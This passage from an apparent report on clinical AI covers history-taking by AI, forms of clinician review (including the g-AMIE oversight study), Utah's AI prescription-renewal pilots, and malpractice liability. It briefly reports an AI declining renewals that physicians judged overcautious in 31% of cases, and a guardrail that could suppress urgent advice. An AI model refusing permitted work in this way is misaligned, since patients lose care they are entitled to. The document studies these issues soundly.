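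Trainees have more to lose because they are still learning to take a history. An experienced doctor who reads "no leg swelling" may remember a patient whose clot began with a sore calf, and ask again. A trainee who has mostly read finished histories has fewer such memories, and less practice at noticing hesitation, following up a vague answer and deciding when to stop. Finished histories also leave out the irrelevant parts, so the trainee doesn't learn to tell what is relevant.

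Xu and colleagues found that medical students deferred to the AI more than primary care physicians did. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who treat a language model as an answer engine may generate fewer hypotheses of their own, but much of the literature it draws on here consists of opinion papers and surveys. These studies did not test whether doctors who receive AI histories become worse at taking histories themselves, which is a reasonable worry but has little direct evidence behind it so far.

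Medical schools have started to teach the subject. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then did an exercise in a web application with a built-in chatbot. Lectures on AI's weaknesses are probably not enough, given how much flawed advice affected physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training.

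A teaching clinic can give trainees regular practice without switching the AI off. For one patient in five, say, the trainee could take the history before opening the AI report, while the AI's alerts still go to the nurse. If each history takes ten minutes and the trainee sees ten patients a day, this adds 20 minutes a day. Comparing the two histories will sometimes show that the trainee forgot a question the AI asked, such as whether anyone in the family has had clots, or that the AI asked about ankles but wrote "legs".

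Committing to a diagnosis first adds almost no work in this setting, because trainees already present their patients to a senior doctor. The senior can ask "What do you think it is, and what would be dangerous to miss?" before either of them opens the AI's list.

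## Reviewing and approving the AI's work

A senior doctor can supervise a trainee by sitting in on visits, by hearing about each patient before the trainee gives any advice, or by reading a few of the trainee's notes each month. A clinic can review an AI's work in similar ways. These methods differ greatly in how much of clinicians' time they take and in whether a correction comes soon enough to help the patient.

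### Four forms of review

Only live supervision, which the Boston clinic study used, reliably lets a clinician add a missing question while the patient is still answering. It takes the clinician at least as long as the interview, so it mainly suits a trial or the first weeks of a service.

A clinician can also check each reply shortly after the AI writes it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how the insurer Alan does this with Mo, a chatbot that patients can choose for many complaints, though not for high-risk conversations. A general practitioner (GP) has to rate every reply within 15 minutes, and can edit replies or take over. Afterwards the GP reads the whole transcript and writes a summary for the patient. One GP could follow several conversations this way, but would have to catch up on each one every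 time they returned to it. And if patients see replies immediately, a wrong one can go uncorrected for up to 15 minutes, by which time the 52-year-old with the swollen calf may have read that she should rest her leg and closed the app.

In asynchronous review, the clinician checks the AI's work after the conversation and before any advice reaches the patient. In an audit, the AI's output goes straight to the patient, and a clinician reads a sample of it later.

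The table estimates the clinician time each form takes for 100 patients. It assumes a 20-minute interview with 15 replies, and a full consultation of the same length. The figure for asynchronous review uses the 60% that Vedadi and colleagues measured. The figure for Mo's method assumes half a minute per reply and five minutes at the end.

| Form of review | Clinician time | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
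|---|---|---|---|
| Live supervision | At least 33 hours | Missing questions, wrong replies and emergencies, while the patient is there | Mistakes in the summary, which the AI writes afterwards |
| Each reply within minutes | About 21 hours, in short pieces | Wrong replies, soon after the AI writes them | Harm done before the GP reads the reply |
| Every case, asynchronously | 20 hours | Errors in the history, diagnoses and plan, before the patient gets advice | Emergencies that can't wait for the reviewer |
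| Audit of one case in ten | 2 hours | Faults that recur, or that begin when the supplier changes the model | Nine out of ten individual mistakes, and the tenth until it is too late |

An audit takes little work, but it is slow to find rare dangerous decisions. If one AI decision in 500 is dangerous and the clinic reads 100 of its 1,000 cases each month, it has only an 18% chance of finding a dangerous decision in any one month. Over a year the chance rises to 91%, but by then about 24 patients will have received one.

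The clinic can improve those odds by choosing some cases deliberately. ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, passes questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. That works if the software can identify the questions it can't answer. In Boston, AMIE's confidence didn't predict whether it was right, so an intake service would do better to select cases by symptom. For example, it could review every case of new breathlessness and a random sample of the rest.

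### How the simulated oversight study worked

Vedadi and colleagues, nearly all of them at Google, built g-AMIE to test asynchronous review. It divides the work among three agents that run on Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model. The first agent interviews the patient much as AMIE did in Boston, but instead of presenting possible diagnoses at the end, it tells her that a physician will receive the transcript.

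The second is the guardrail agent, which checks every reply before the patient sees it. If a reply contains individual medical advice, the agent makes up to three attempts to rewrite it. The researchers defined such advice as a diagnosis, or a recommendation about treatment, tests, referral or lifestyle, that is tailored to the patient. They added this agent because an AI told to withhold advice may still give it when a worried patient keeps asking. When an actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry but declined to discuss specific possibilities.

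A guardrail this broad could be dangerous for the 52-year-old. "Go to hospital today" is a recommendation based on her particular symptoms, so a strict guardrail would remove it. A clinic that copies this design has to exempt its approved emergency messages and test that they reach patients.

The third agent writes a SOAP note, a format many doctors already use. The letters stand for subjective (the patient's account), objective (measurements and examination findings), assessment (the possible diagnoses, with reasons) and plan. The agent writes the sections in that order, so that it establishes the facts before interpreting them, and then drafts a message to the patient. After a typed interview, the objective section is often empty, which makes it clear that nobody has examined the patient.

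The reviewing physician sees all this on one screen, which the researchers designed with the help of ten outpatient physicians. The transcript is on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

An examination centre wrote 60 cases. Half involved conditions that physician associates are expected to handle independently under British guidance, and half did not. Actors played each case three times, once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and once with one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Both groups of clinicians had to withhold advice and write the same kind of note. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the results without knowing who had taken the history. Independent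 physicians then rated the conversations, the notes and the reviewers' decisions, and an AI judge scored the diagnoses and plans against the answers written for each case.

| Measure | g-AMIE | The two clinician groups |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% and 91.7% |
| Red-flag questions covered | 64.2% | 40.0% and 51.7% |
| Right diagnosis first on the list | 81.7% | 53.3% and 63.3% |
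| Recommended next steps included in the plan | 38.5% | 32.9% and 34.1% |
| Patient message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% and 93.3% |
| Record sufficient for later care | 80.0% | 53.3% and 75.0% |
| Reviewer's decision appropriate | 50.0% | 28.3% and 40.0% |

The 90% in the first row is less certain than it looks, because only one rater judged each conversation. When three people labelled 1,309 turns from earlier conversations, they agreed on 80%. Some of the advice was trivial, as when g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. The rater found no case in which g-AMIE had definitely given individual advice.

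Red-flag coverage matters more for safety. Each case came with ten questions that the examiners considered important, and g-AMIE covered between six and seven on average. Vedadi and colleagues point out that good clinicians wouldn't ask all ten either. But an unasked question is the hardest mistake for a later reviewer to correct, because the answer isn't in the transcript. The reviewer has to notice the gap and then contact the patient.

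Reviewers did much better with invented or misremembered facts, which they could check against the transcript. The rate of these errors was 12.5% for g-AMIE, compared with 14.3% and 21% for the clinicians. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, so it rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Based on interviews and their reading of the edits, the researchers reported that reviewers consistently corrected such errors.

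### Edits that did not help

The reviewers often edited g-AMIE's work, and believed that 40% of the sections they read, across all three groups, needed a change that mattered clinically. The independent raters mostly disagreed with them about the value of those changes. The raters judged that the edits improved 4 of g-AMIE's 60 diagnoses (6.7%), left 43 (71.7%) about as good as before and made 13 (21.7%) worse.

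Reviewers improved the diagnosis when the draft was weaker, in 20% of the cases from the primary care physicians and 16.7% of those from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

These results do not justify sending g-AMIE's drafts out unread. The raters considered only 30 of the reviewers' 60 final decisions appropriate, mostly because they thought the reviewers had not edited the notes as they should have. Reviewers accepted 56 of g-AMIE's 60 messages, so at least 26 of the accepted messages went out after a decision that an independent physician considered wrong. In those cases, the reviewer may have left in a mistake or introduced one.

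How the reviewers spent their effort may be part of the explanation. G-AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians', and reviewers often shortened them by deleting the reasons for the diagnoses. A rater may well give a list of diagnoses a lower mark without those reasons, even though the patient is no worse off. Reviewers made the most changes to the plan, where they added tests or a more urgent referral. The plan was also g-AMIE's weakest area, with well under half of the recommended steps included, but the edits brought no statistically significant improvement.

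The comparison with clinicians needs just as much care. Stutz and Harris (2025), in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, stress that neither clinician group had any training in this workflow, and that the study probably underestimates them considerably. Primary care physicians learn to ask questions and test diagnoses at the same time, and they usually tell the patient what they think. In the study, they had to take a history by typing, keep their opinion from the patient and write to a colleague. The reviewers had supervised people before, but the screen was unfamiliar, and those interviewed found the work mentally demanding.

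A clinic can still learn from this misdirected effort, because reviewers given a text box will tidy the text. A better screen might hide the AI's reasons until the reviewer wants them, and ask whether a dangerous condition is still possible given the history and whether someone needs to examine the patient. For the 52-year-old, those answers matter far more than whether her note is 150 or 400 words long.

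### When review stops saving time

Reviewing g-AMIE's work took about 60% as long as a full typed consultation had taken physicians in an earlier study. If a full consultation lasts 20 minutes, 100 of them take 2,000 minutes and 100 reviews take 1,200, which saves 800 minutes. But some patients will need a full consultation after the review. Each of them uses up 20 of the minutes saved, so the saving has gone once there are 40 such patients. If *q* is the share of patients who need both, review saves time only when

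$$0.6 + q < 1, \quad \text{so} \quad q < 0.4$$

In the simulation, the reviewers asked for a follow-up consultation in 4 of g-AMIE's 60 cases. At that rate, the total time would be about 67% of that needed for full consultations. Real clinics would probably need more follow-ups. Reviewers complained that the screen gave them too few ways to contact the patient or arrange more urgent care, and the patients were actors, so a physical examination would have served no purpose.

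The 40% limit depends on how long consultations take. If a follow-up takes half as long as a full consultation because the history is already on the screen, up to 80% of patients could have one before the saving disappears. But people type more slowly than they talk. If a spoken consultation would take 15 minutes instead of 20, a 12-minute review uses 80% of that time and the limit falls to 20%.

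Most intake services in use today are for patients who already have an appointment, so a separate review of every case would be in addition to the visit. The review would have to shorten the visit by more than 60% to make up for the time it takes. In the Chinese referral trial, consultations with PreA were about 29% shorter. Reviewing every case at this length therefore makes sense where it can replace visits. Where it can't, the clinician seeing the patient should also check the AI's work, and somebody else needs to step in only for alerts.

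### Whether a human check still helps

G-AMIE's 13 worsened diagnoses seem to support Emanuel and his co-authors, who expect human correction to make the work of an AI worse when the AI is better than humans. Besides the 106 experiments that their essay cites, they rely on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. According to Medical Economics, the review found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. One reason the essay gives is algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a program's advice even after hearing that the program is more accurate. About three quarters of studies on the subject find this tendency, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. The other reason is that clinicians who rely on AI lose some of the skill they would need to correct it.

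The paper uses chess as its example of where this leads. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, but for some years afterwards a strong player with a computer could still beat a computer alone. By 2017, the best programs played better without human help.

In chess, though, the human and the computer see the same board, while a clinician who examines the patient learns things that an intake AI can't. The four authors accept a version of this point for work such as surgery and childbirth, which today's robots can't do alone. To the extent that the experiments on human–AI teams gave both partners the same written case, they provide little evidence about the value of an examination. A physician in an office who only rereads the transcript is also in a weaker position than one who examines the patient, because they have no more information than the AI had.

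Rare harms are a second reason to keep checking the AI's work. A count of better and worse diagnoses treats all changes as equal. If the reviewers' edits made 13 lists slightly less complete, but one of the four improvements added a clot that g-AMIE had left out, the patients as a group would be better off. Vedadi and colleagues did not measure harm, so nobody knows whether the edits helped or harmed patients overall. Medical Economics mentions a few studies since 2024 in which physicians matched or beat AI, including on cases with unusual features and on an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes. A reviewer who is worse than the AI on average may still be worth having for patients like these.

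The third reason is accountability. The American College of Physicians objects to letting AI approve prescription renewals without a physician who reviews the decision at the time and takes responsibility for it. This argument doesn't depend on whether the physician or the AI is more accurate. But it holds only if the physician actually reviews the decision, because a physician who signs drafts without reading them can't explain them to a patient.

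The evidence for AI acting alone is best where the task is narrow and the result is easy to measure. In a 2023 randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin using a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Blood sugar readings show within days whether a dose was wrong, but there is no comparable way to correct an intake AI's mistake when it has told a woman with a clot to wait for her appointment.

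### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing how far a state can remove human review. A state office can suspend certain laws for a company during a trial, and since January 2026 it has let Doctronic, a telehealth company, use AI to renew existing prescriptions. The AI confirms the patient's identity, reads a photo of the pill bottle, checks a national pharmacy database, and asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. It then approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew controlled drugs.

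The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reduces human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks each prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians check every decision after it is made. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. In all three phases, pharmacists can refer any renewal to a Doctronic physician, and patients can ask for one.

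The samples are small for establishing that serious errors are rare. Doctronic's list has about 190 medicines, so the first phase averages little more than one patient per medicine. If physicians find no serious error in 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, and after 1,250 cases without one, it could still be about 0.25%.

The list includes apixaban, a blood thinner that the 52-year-old might well take after treatment for a clot. Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the state medical board, says in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) that such drugs become dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last prescription. He often finds that a patient's situation has changed after six months. The board learned of the pilot from the news and asked the state in a letter to stop it, arguing that each refill requires a fresh clinical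 assessment (Utah Medical Board, 2026). The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that several medical professionals had examined the plan before the launch. The state has since removed some medicines from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

The early results are encouraging but need careful reading. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and the company's reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

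That second figure is too high, because the second physician saw only the cases in which the first had hesitated. Second physicians would probably also have questioned some of the renewals that the first had approved. The 91% is fairer, and it may still be as high as anyone could expect, since the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

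When the AI declined to renew a prescription, physicians considered it overcautious in 31% of cases. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, said the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That might be sensible, but the agreement figures describe the system before any such tuning, so a more permissive version would need a new evaluation.

Human review has continued for longer than Doctronic hoped. In July, Perrone reported that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Fierce Healthcare found the pilot still in its first phase seven months after the launch, with a physician approving every renewal. It also describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, far less than the agreement requires. About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the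 Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

In October, Utah extended the approach with pilots for acne prescriptions, refills and pelvic floor care plans (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The acne service, from Nolla Health, is the first in Utah in which AI issues initial prescriptions, again with three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). Issuing a first prescription is closer to diagnosis than renewing one, because no doctor has already decided that the patient needs the medicine. But acne is visible and seldom urgent, so success there wouldn't show that an AI can safely decide what to do about breathlessness.

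### How to recognise an empty review

In another Utah pilot, Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians have to agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000 before the state reduces review to a monthly sample. These pass marks are better than a vague promise of safety, but careless review would help the AI meet them, because a physician who approves every request without reading it always agrees with the AI.

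Doctronic's figures suggest that physicians agree with one another only about 91% of the time. If so, another physician in the AI's place would fail both tests. Psychiatric renewals may be more clear-cut, or Legion may count agreement more generously. If neither is true, the state should respond to a 99% agreement rate by examining the reviewers more closely.

An approval rate near 100% is a warning sign of careless reviewing, although it can also mean that the AI is very good. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious fault. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of the faults approves 96% of the drafts, and a careless one who catches 10% approves 99.5%, a difference that a clinic could spot. If only five drafts are faulty, the two reviewers approve 99.6% and about 99.9%, and the clinic can no longer tell them apart by their approval rates.

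The time a reviewer spends on a case helps to distinguish careful review from cursory approval. A 1,200-word transcript and a 400-word note take nearly seven minutes to read at 240 words per minute. An experienced reviewer may read the note closely and skim the transcript, so two or three minutes could be reasonable, but twenty seconds is too short. It is also suspicious if long cases take no longer than short ones, or if times shrink steadily towards the end of a shift. A long time is only weak evidence of careful review, because the reviewer may have left the page open while doing something else.

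The best way for a clinic to test a reviewer is to add invented cases with known faults to the reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer catches. In one case, the patient might tell the AI that her ankles aren't swollen, while the note says "no leg swelling". A reviewer would find that error only by comparing the note with the transcript. Other cases should leave out a red-flag question, because the simulated oversight study suggests that reviewers handle wrong facts better than missing ones. The trial in Pakistan, in which flawed AI advice misled trained physicians, gives reason to expect that reviewers will miss many of the planted errors.

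Reviewers should know that the clinic plants cases, but not when, and the software must block any message from a planted case. Twenty planted cases per reviewer would take about four hours in all. Twenty cases are too few to rank individuals, since a reviewer who catches 16 could have a true catch rate from about 56% to 94%. If five reviewers together caught the same share, the clinic's rate would be between roughly 71% and 87%.

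If reviewers miss most planted errors, telling them to concentrate probably won't be enough. The clinic can give them fewer cases per hour, shorten the notes, or send them only the complaints for which a miss would be dangerous. It should not treat a signature as evidence that someone checked the AI's work. In the later phases of Utah's renewal pilot, for example, a Doctronic physician will remain the named prescriber even when the AI has decided alone, according to Drug Topics (2026). If the clinic can't get its reviewers to catch planted errors, its AI is in effect unsupervised, and the clinic should let it do only what it would trust an AI to do alone.

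## Who is liable when a diagnosis is missed

A physician who signs the AI's work without reading it may still be held liable for a missed diagnosis, and so may the clinic that bought the software and the company that made it. The law varies by country, and by state within the United States, but an injured patient usually has three routes to compensation, each requiring her to prove different things.

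### Three routes to compensation

The most familiar route is a negligence claim against the clinician. The patient has to prove that the clinician owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach harmed her. Breach means falling below the standard of care, which is what the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the same situation. A wrong diagnosis doesn't prove breach by itself, because careful doctors also miss clots.

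The clinic can be liable in two ways. An employer generally has to pay for its employees' negligence at work, so if the patient proves her case against an employed doctor, she doesn't have to show that the clinic did anything wrong. The clinic can also be negligent itself, for example if it bought a tool without testing it or sent alerts to an inbox that nobody read.

The third route is product liability, a claim against the maker. The patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured her. In principle, she doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. For a design defect, though, many American courts ask whether the maker could reasonably have designed the product more safely, which is close to asking whether it was careless. She can also claim that the maker failed to warn of a known risk. All this depends on whether the software counts as a product. George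 Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explains that if it does, a well-developed body of law applies, which some people consider highly punitive.

A failure-to-warn claim also depends on who receives the AI's output. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, American courts have long held that a drug maker meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who knows the patient and can pass the warning on. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, argue that the doctrine may still protect an AI developer whose software advises only clinicians, but that it gives no protection when the software advises patients directly. A maker whose system shows its diagnoses to the patient therefore takes on more legal risk than one whose system sends them only to the doctor.

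Causation is often the hardest thing to prove. In most courts, the patient must show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Suppose that 30 in 100 patients like the 52-year-old die or suffer lasting damage if nobody treats the clot, but only 8 in 100 do with prompt treatment. These figures are invented. Prompt treatment would then have prevented 22 of the 30 bad outcomes, so the probability that the missed diagnosis caused hers is

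$$\frac{30 - 8}{30} \approx 73\%$$

If a two-day delay in diagnosis raises a patient's risk of harm from 8 to 12 in 100 and the harm occurs, the probability that the delay caused it is 33%. That is too low for a claim about the delay to succeed, even if everyone agrees that the clinic was careless. Some American states compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to do so in a cancer case in 2005.

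### Three ways to miss the same clot

In each version below, the woman with the swollen calf keeps her appointment in two days. The clinician, an employee of the clinic, diagnoses a chest infection and sends her home with antibiotics. She collapses that night and survives with permanent damage.

| What happened | Clinician | Clinic | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI never asked about her calf | Exposed, for not asking or examining her legs | Exposed, especially if it never tested the questions | Most exposed of the three versions |
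| The AI listed a clot, and the clinician did not read the report | Highly exposed | Exposed, more so if reports were hard to find or came late | Little exposed, unless the system should have sent an alert |
| The clinician read the report and disagreed | Depends on the reasons and the examination | Pays if the clinician was negligent | Little exposed |

In the first version, the clinician can't simply blame the AI, because a reasonable doctor who sees a breathless patient would consider a clot whatever the summary contains. The clinician has a better defence if the report wrongly listed "no leg swelling", but the patient's lawyer will ask why nobody looked. How liability is divided between the clinic and the maker depends largely on the AI's instructions. If the clinic set the AI to ask every breathless patient about leg swelling and the software skipped the question, the patient can argue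 that the software was defective. If the clinic deleted the question to shorten the interview, the maker will blame the clinic. The transcript and a dated copy of the settings would show which happened.

Failing to read an AI report is much like failing to read a blood test result. The clinician had the warning and didn't look at it, which is hard to defend. The clinic shares the blame if it made reading the report difficult, for instance by emailing it separately from the patient's record, as the Boston researchers had to. The log of opened reports that would help a clinic study its service would also be evidence in a liability claim, and could help either side.

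Disagreeing with the AI isn't negligent in itself. Suppose the clinician examined the woman's leg, confirmed the swelling and tenderness, and still thought an infection more likely. Her Wells score would be 3, which calls for a D-dimer blood test before any scan. If the clinician ordered the test and the result was normal, they followed accepted practice and were unlucky. If they wrote "muscle strain" and ordered no tests, an expert witness would probably call the care substandard, and the AI's list would make the omission look worse.

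### What contracts and disclaimers change

A contract between the clinic and its supplier decides which of them ends up paying, but the patient can still sue either of them. The contract usually does this through an indemnity, a promise by one side to cover the other's losses. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, an analysis by an American law firm, advises health care organisations to negotiate an indemnity for invented facts and undertriage, and to check that their insurance covers AI claims. An indemnity may not cover the whole loss. If a court awards the woman $2 million against the clinic and the supplier has capped its indemnity at one year's fees of $60,000, the clinic and its insurer still pay $1.94 million.

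A disclaimer to the patient protects suppliers less than many may hope. "This is not medical advice" can help show that she should not have relied on the AI alone, but it's less convincing on a screen that has just given her a ranked list of diagnoses. Clinics generally can't make patients sign away negligence claims either. California's Supreme Court refused to enforce such a waiver against a hospital patient in 1963, and British law bars businesses from excluding liability for death or injury caused by their negligence.

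A disclaimer to the clinician, such as "the physician must verify all information", may have more effect, because it supports the maker's argument that a professional stood between the software and the patient. That argument is weak if the clinician couldn't have verified the information. For example, if the AI never asked a question, the doctor has no answer to check, though they can still ask the question themselves.

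### At fault for following AI, and for ignoring it

For now, following the AI is not a defence on its own. ArentFox Schiff warn that providers who "rubber stamp" the AI's assessments risk a negligence claim. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology*, which discusses European law, adds that the medical profession has not yet developed standards for using AI, so courts have to apply the general test of whether the physician took reasonable care.

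The standard could move the other way as AI improves. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, some commentators expect courts to find physicians negligent for not using an accurate tool that would have prevented the error. Following common practice has not always protected doctors. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State held two eye doctors liable for not giving a woman in her early thirties a pressure test for glaucoma, even though specialists didn't routinely test people under 40. The court reasoned that the test was cheap, harmless and reliable. Few courts have followed that decision. A patient could still make the same argument about AI, although a list of suggested diagnoses is not as harmless as a pressure test because it may mislead the doctor.

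Etkin and Joralemon suggest that clinicians may also have a duty to ask patients whether a chatbot has advised them. American clinicians already have to ask which medicines a patient takes, but this doesn't reliably reveal whether she has stopped a drug on a chatbot's advice or received a diagnosis from one. Etkin and Joralemon cite a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults in which 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those had changed their medicines because of it. If the intake system asks about chatbots, the clinician has to address the answer, or the record will show that they knew and did nothing.

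### How mock jurors judge the doctor

In the United States, lay juries often decide whether care was reasonable. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each member of a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults one of four stories about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a dose five times higher, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every story. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

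Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts. Higher ratings mean a lower risk of liability.

| Average rating | Accepts standard advice | Rejects standard advice | Accepts non-standard advice | Rejects non-standard advice |
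|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians, 2023–2024 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

All four groups judged physicians most harshly for rejecting advice to give standard care. When the AI advised non-standard care, rejecting the advice did not clearly help the physician. American adults in 2020 rated a physician who rejected non-standard advice 1.22 points lower than one who accepted standard advice, even though both gave the same dose and caused the same harm. The two cases differed only in what the AI had recommended.

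The penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023, perhaps because people have become more used to AI making mistakes. But the two samples came from different survey companies, so the change may not be real. Tacconelli and colleagues describe accepting and rejecting non-standard advice as statistically equivalent, but their test only rules out differences of about half a standard deviation or more, which is roughly 0.8 points among American adults. A smaller difference could still matter in a close case.

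Two experiments about a missed brain bleed are more relevant to missed diagnoses than chemotherapy doses are, and both used a yes-or-no verdict. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the first, in which more than 1,300 adults judged a radiologist who had overlooked an abnormality on a scan.

| What participants read about the brain bleed | Sided with the patient |
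|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found it, and the radiologist disagreed | Nearly 75% |

The last row, which resembles the third version of the missed clot, suggests that an AI's correct warning makes the clinician's mistake much harder to defend. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that presenting the AI's error rates helped here too, making participants less severe towards radiologists whom the AI had contradicted. A clinic that knows how many of its AI's alarms are false could give a jury that figure.

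The second experiment in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* varied how the radiologist used the AI. All 282 participants read that the AI had correctly flagged the scan but the radiologist had seen no bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient. That fell to 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had read the scan first without the AI and then again with it.

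This is a legal argument for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they open the AI's list. The radiologist made the same mistake both times, though, so a clinic could adopt the double reading to look better in court without making its patients safer. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have a strong incentive not to disagree with AI, and that this leads to unnecessary tests and worry for patients.

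An intake report could make the incentive stronger. A radiology tool gives one answer, but a list as long as AMIE's usually includes the right diagnosis. In many missed-diagnosis cases, the patient's lawyer could therefore show that the right one was on the clinician's screen, even if it was listed sixth. Jurors may not think of the hundreds of other patients for whom the sixth suggestion was wrong. The short list of dangerous alternatives would be easier to defend, especially if the report had a place to record how the clinician checked each one.

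All these participants read a short text alone. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case, and most malpractice claims settle before trial. The ratings and percentages are useful mainly for comparing the versions.

### Whether responsibility makes doctors more accurate

One argument for holding clinicians fully liable is that they will then check the AI more carefully. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this with licensed hospital physicians in China. They randomly assigned 105 physicians to four groups and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks, 24 in each group. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could then change their answer if it differed from the AI's.

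The groups differed in what they read on screen about responsibility. One group read that the physician was fully responsible, and another that the physician and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. A third had a "dynamic" arrangement, in which reminders of responsibility appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group was not told who was responsible.

| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
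|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Full responsibility made almost no difference to accuracy. Physicians in the dynamic group got about 30 more of their 240 diagnoses right than the control group, a statistically significant gain. Those with equal responsibility got about 23 fewer right, which could be due to chance, but their confidence matched their accuracy significantly less well.

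The equal and dynamic groups both agreed with the AI and changed their answers more often than the other two groups. Liu and Wu found no significant difference between the equal and dynamic groups on either measure, but the two groups' accuracy differed by 22 percentage points, so the reminders may have helped physicians choose which advice to take. Liu and Wu suggest that people who share responsibility leave some of the thinking to the AI, but they did not measure how responsible the physicians felt.

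The groups were small, the physicians knew which arrangement they had, and reading a sentence on a screen is different from facing a lawsuit. Reminders may also lose their effect once a doctor has seen hundreds of them. Even so, the experiment doesn't support the idea that putting all the blame on the clinician improves diagnosis. The results fit better with asking for a reason when a disagreement arises, which a clinic can do without any change in the law.

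### Blame without control

Critics object that the clinician takes the blame for a system they didn't choose, can't inspect and can't change. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* expected to be liable for following bad advice and said the lack of clear law made every such decision "feel like standing on sand."

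*From “assistant” to “autonomous”* explains that language models make the problem worse because the learned intermediary doctrine assumes that the doctor can judge a product's risks for the patient. When a model writes fluent reasoning based on invented evidence, a busy clinician is less able than the developer to detect the failure. Insurance covers most of the financial cost, but a malpractice payment made on an American doctor's behalf is recorded in a national database that future employers check. No comparable record follows the model from one clinic to the next.

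The argument for holding the clinician liable is that someone must answer to the patient, and the clinician controls the most important final steps. Clinicians can ask an open question, examine a leg and order a test regardless of how the AI works. Doctors have long relied on laboratories and scanners they can't inspect, and European law doesn't hold a physician liable for a technical fault as such, as *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* notes. *Beyond Automation* argues that several parties can share responsibility without it disappearing, as long as courts assess product defects, organisational failures and professional mistakes separately.

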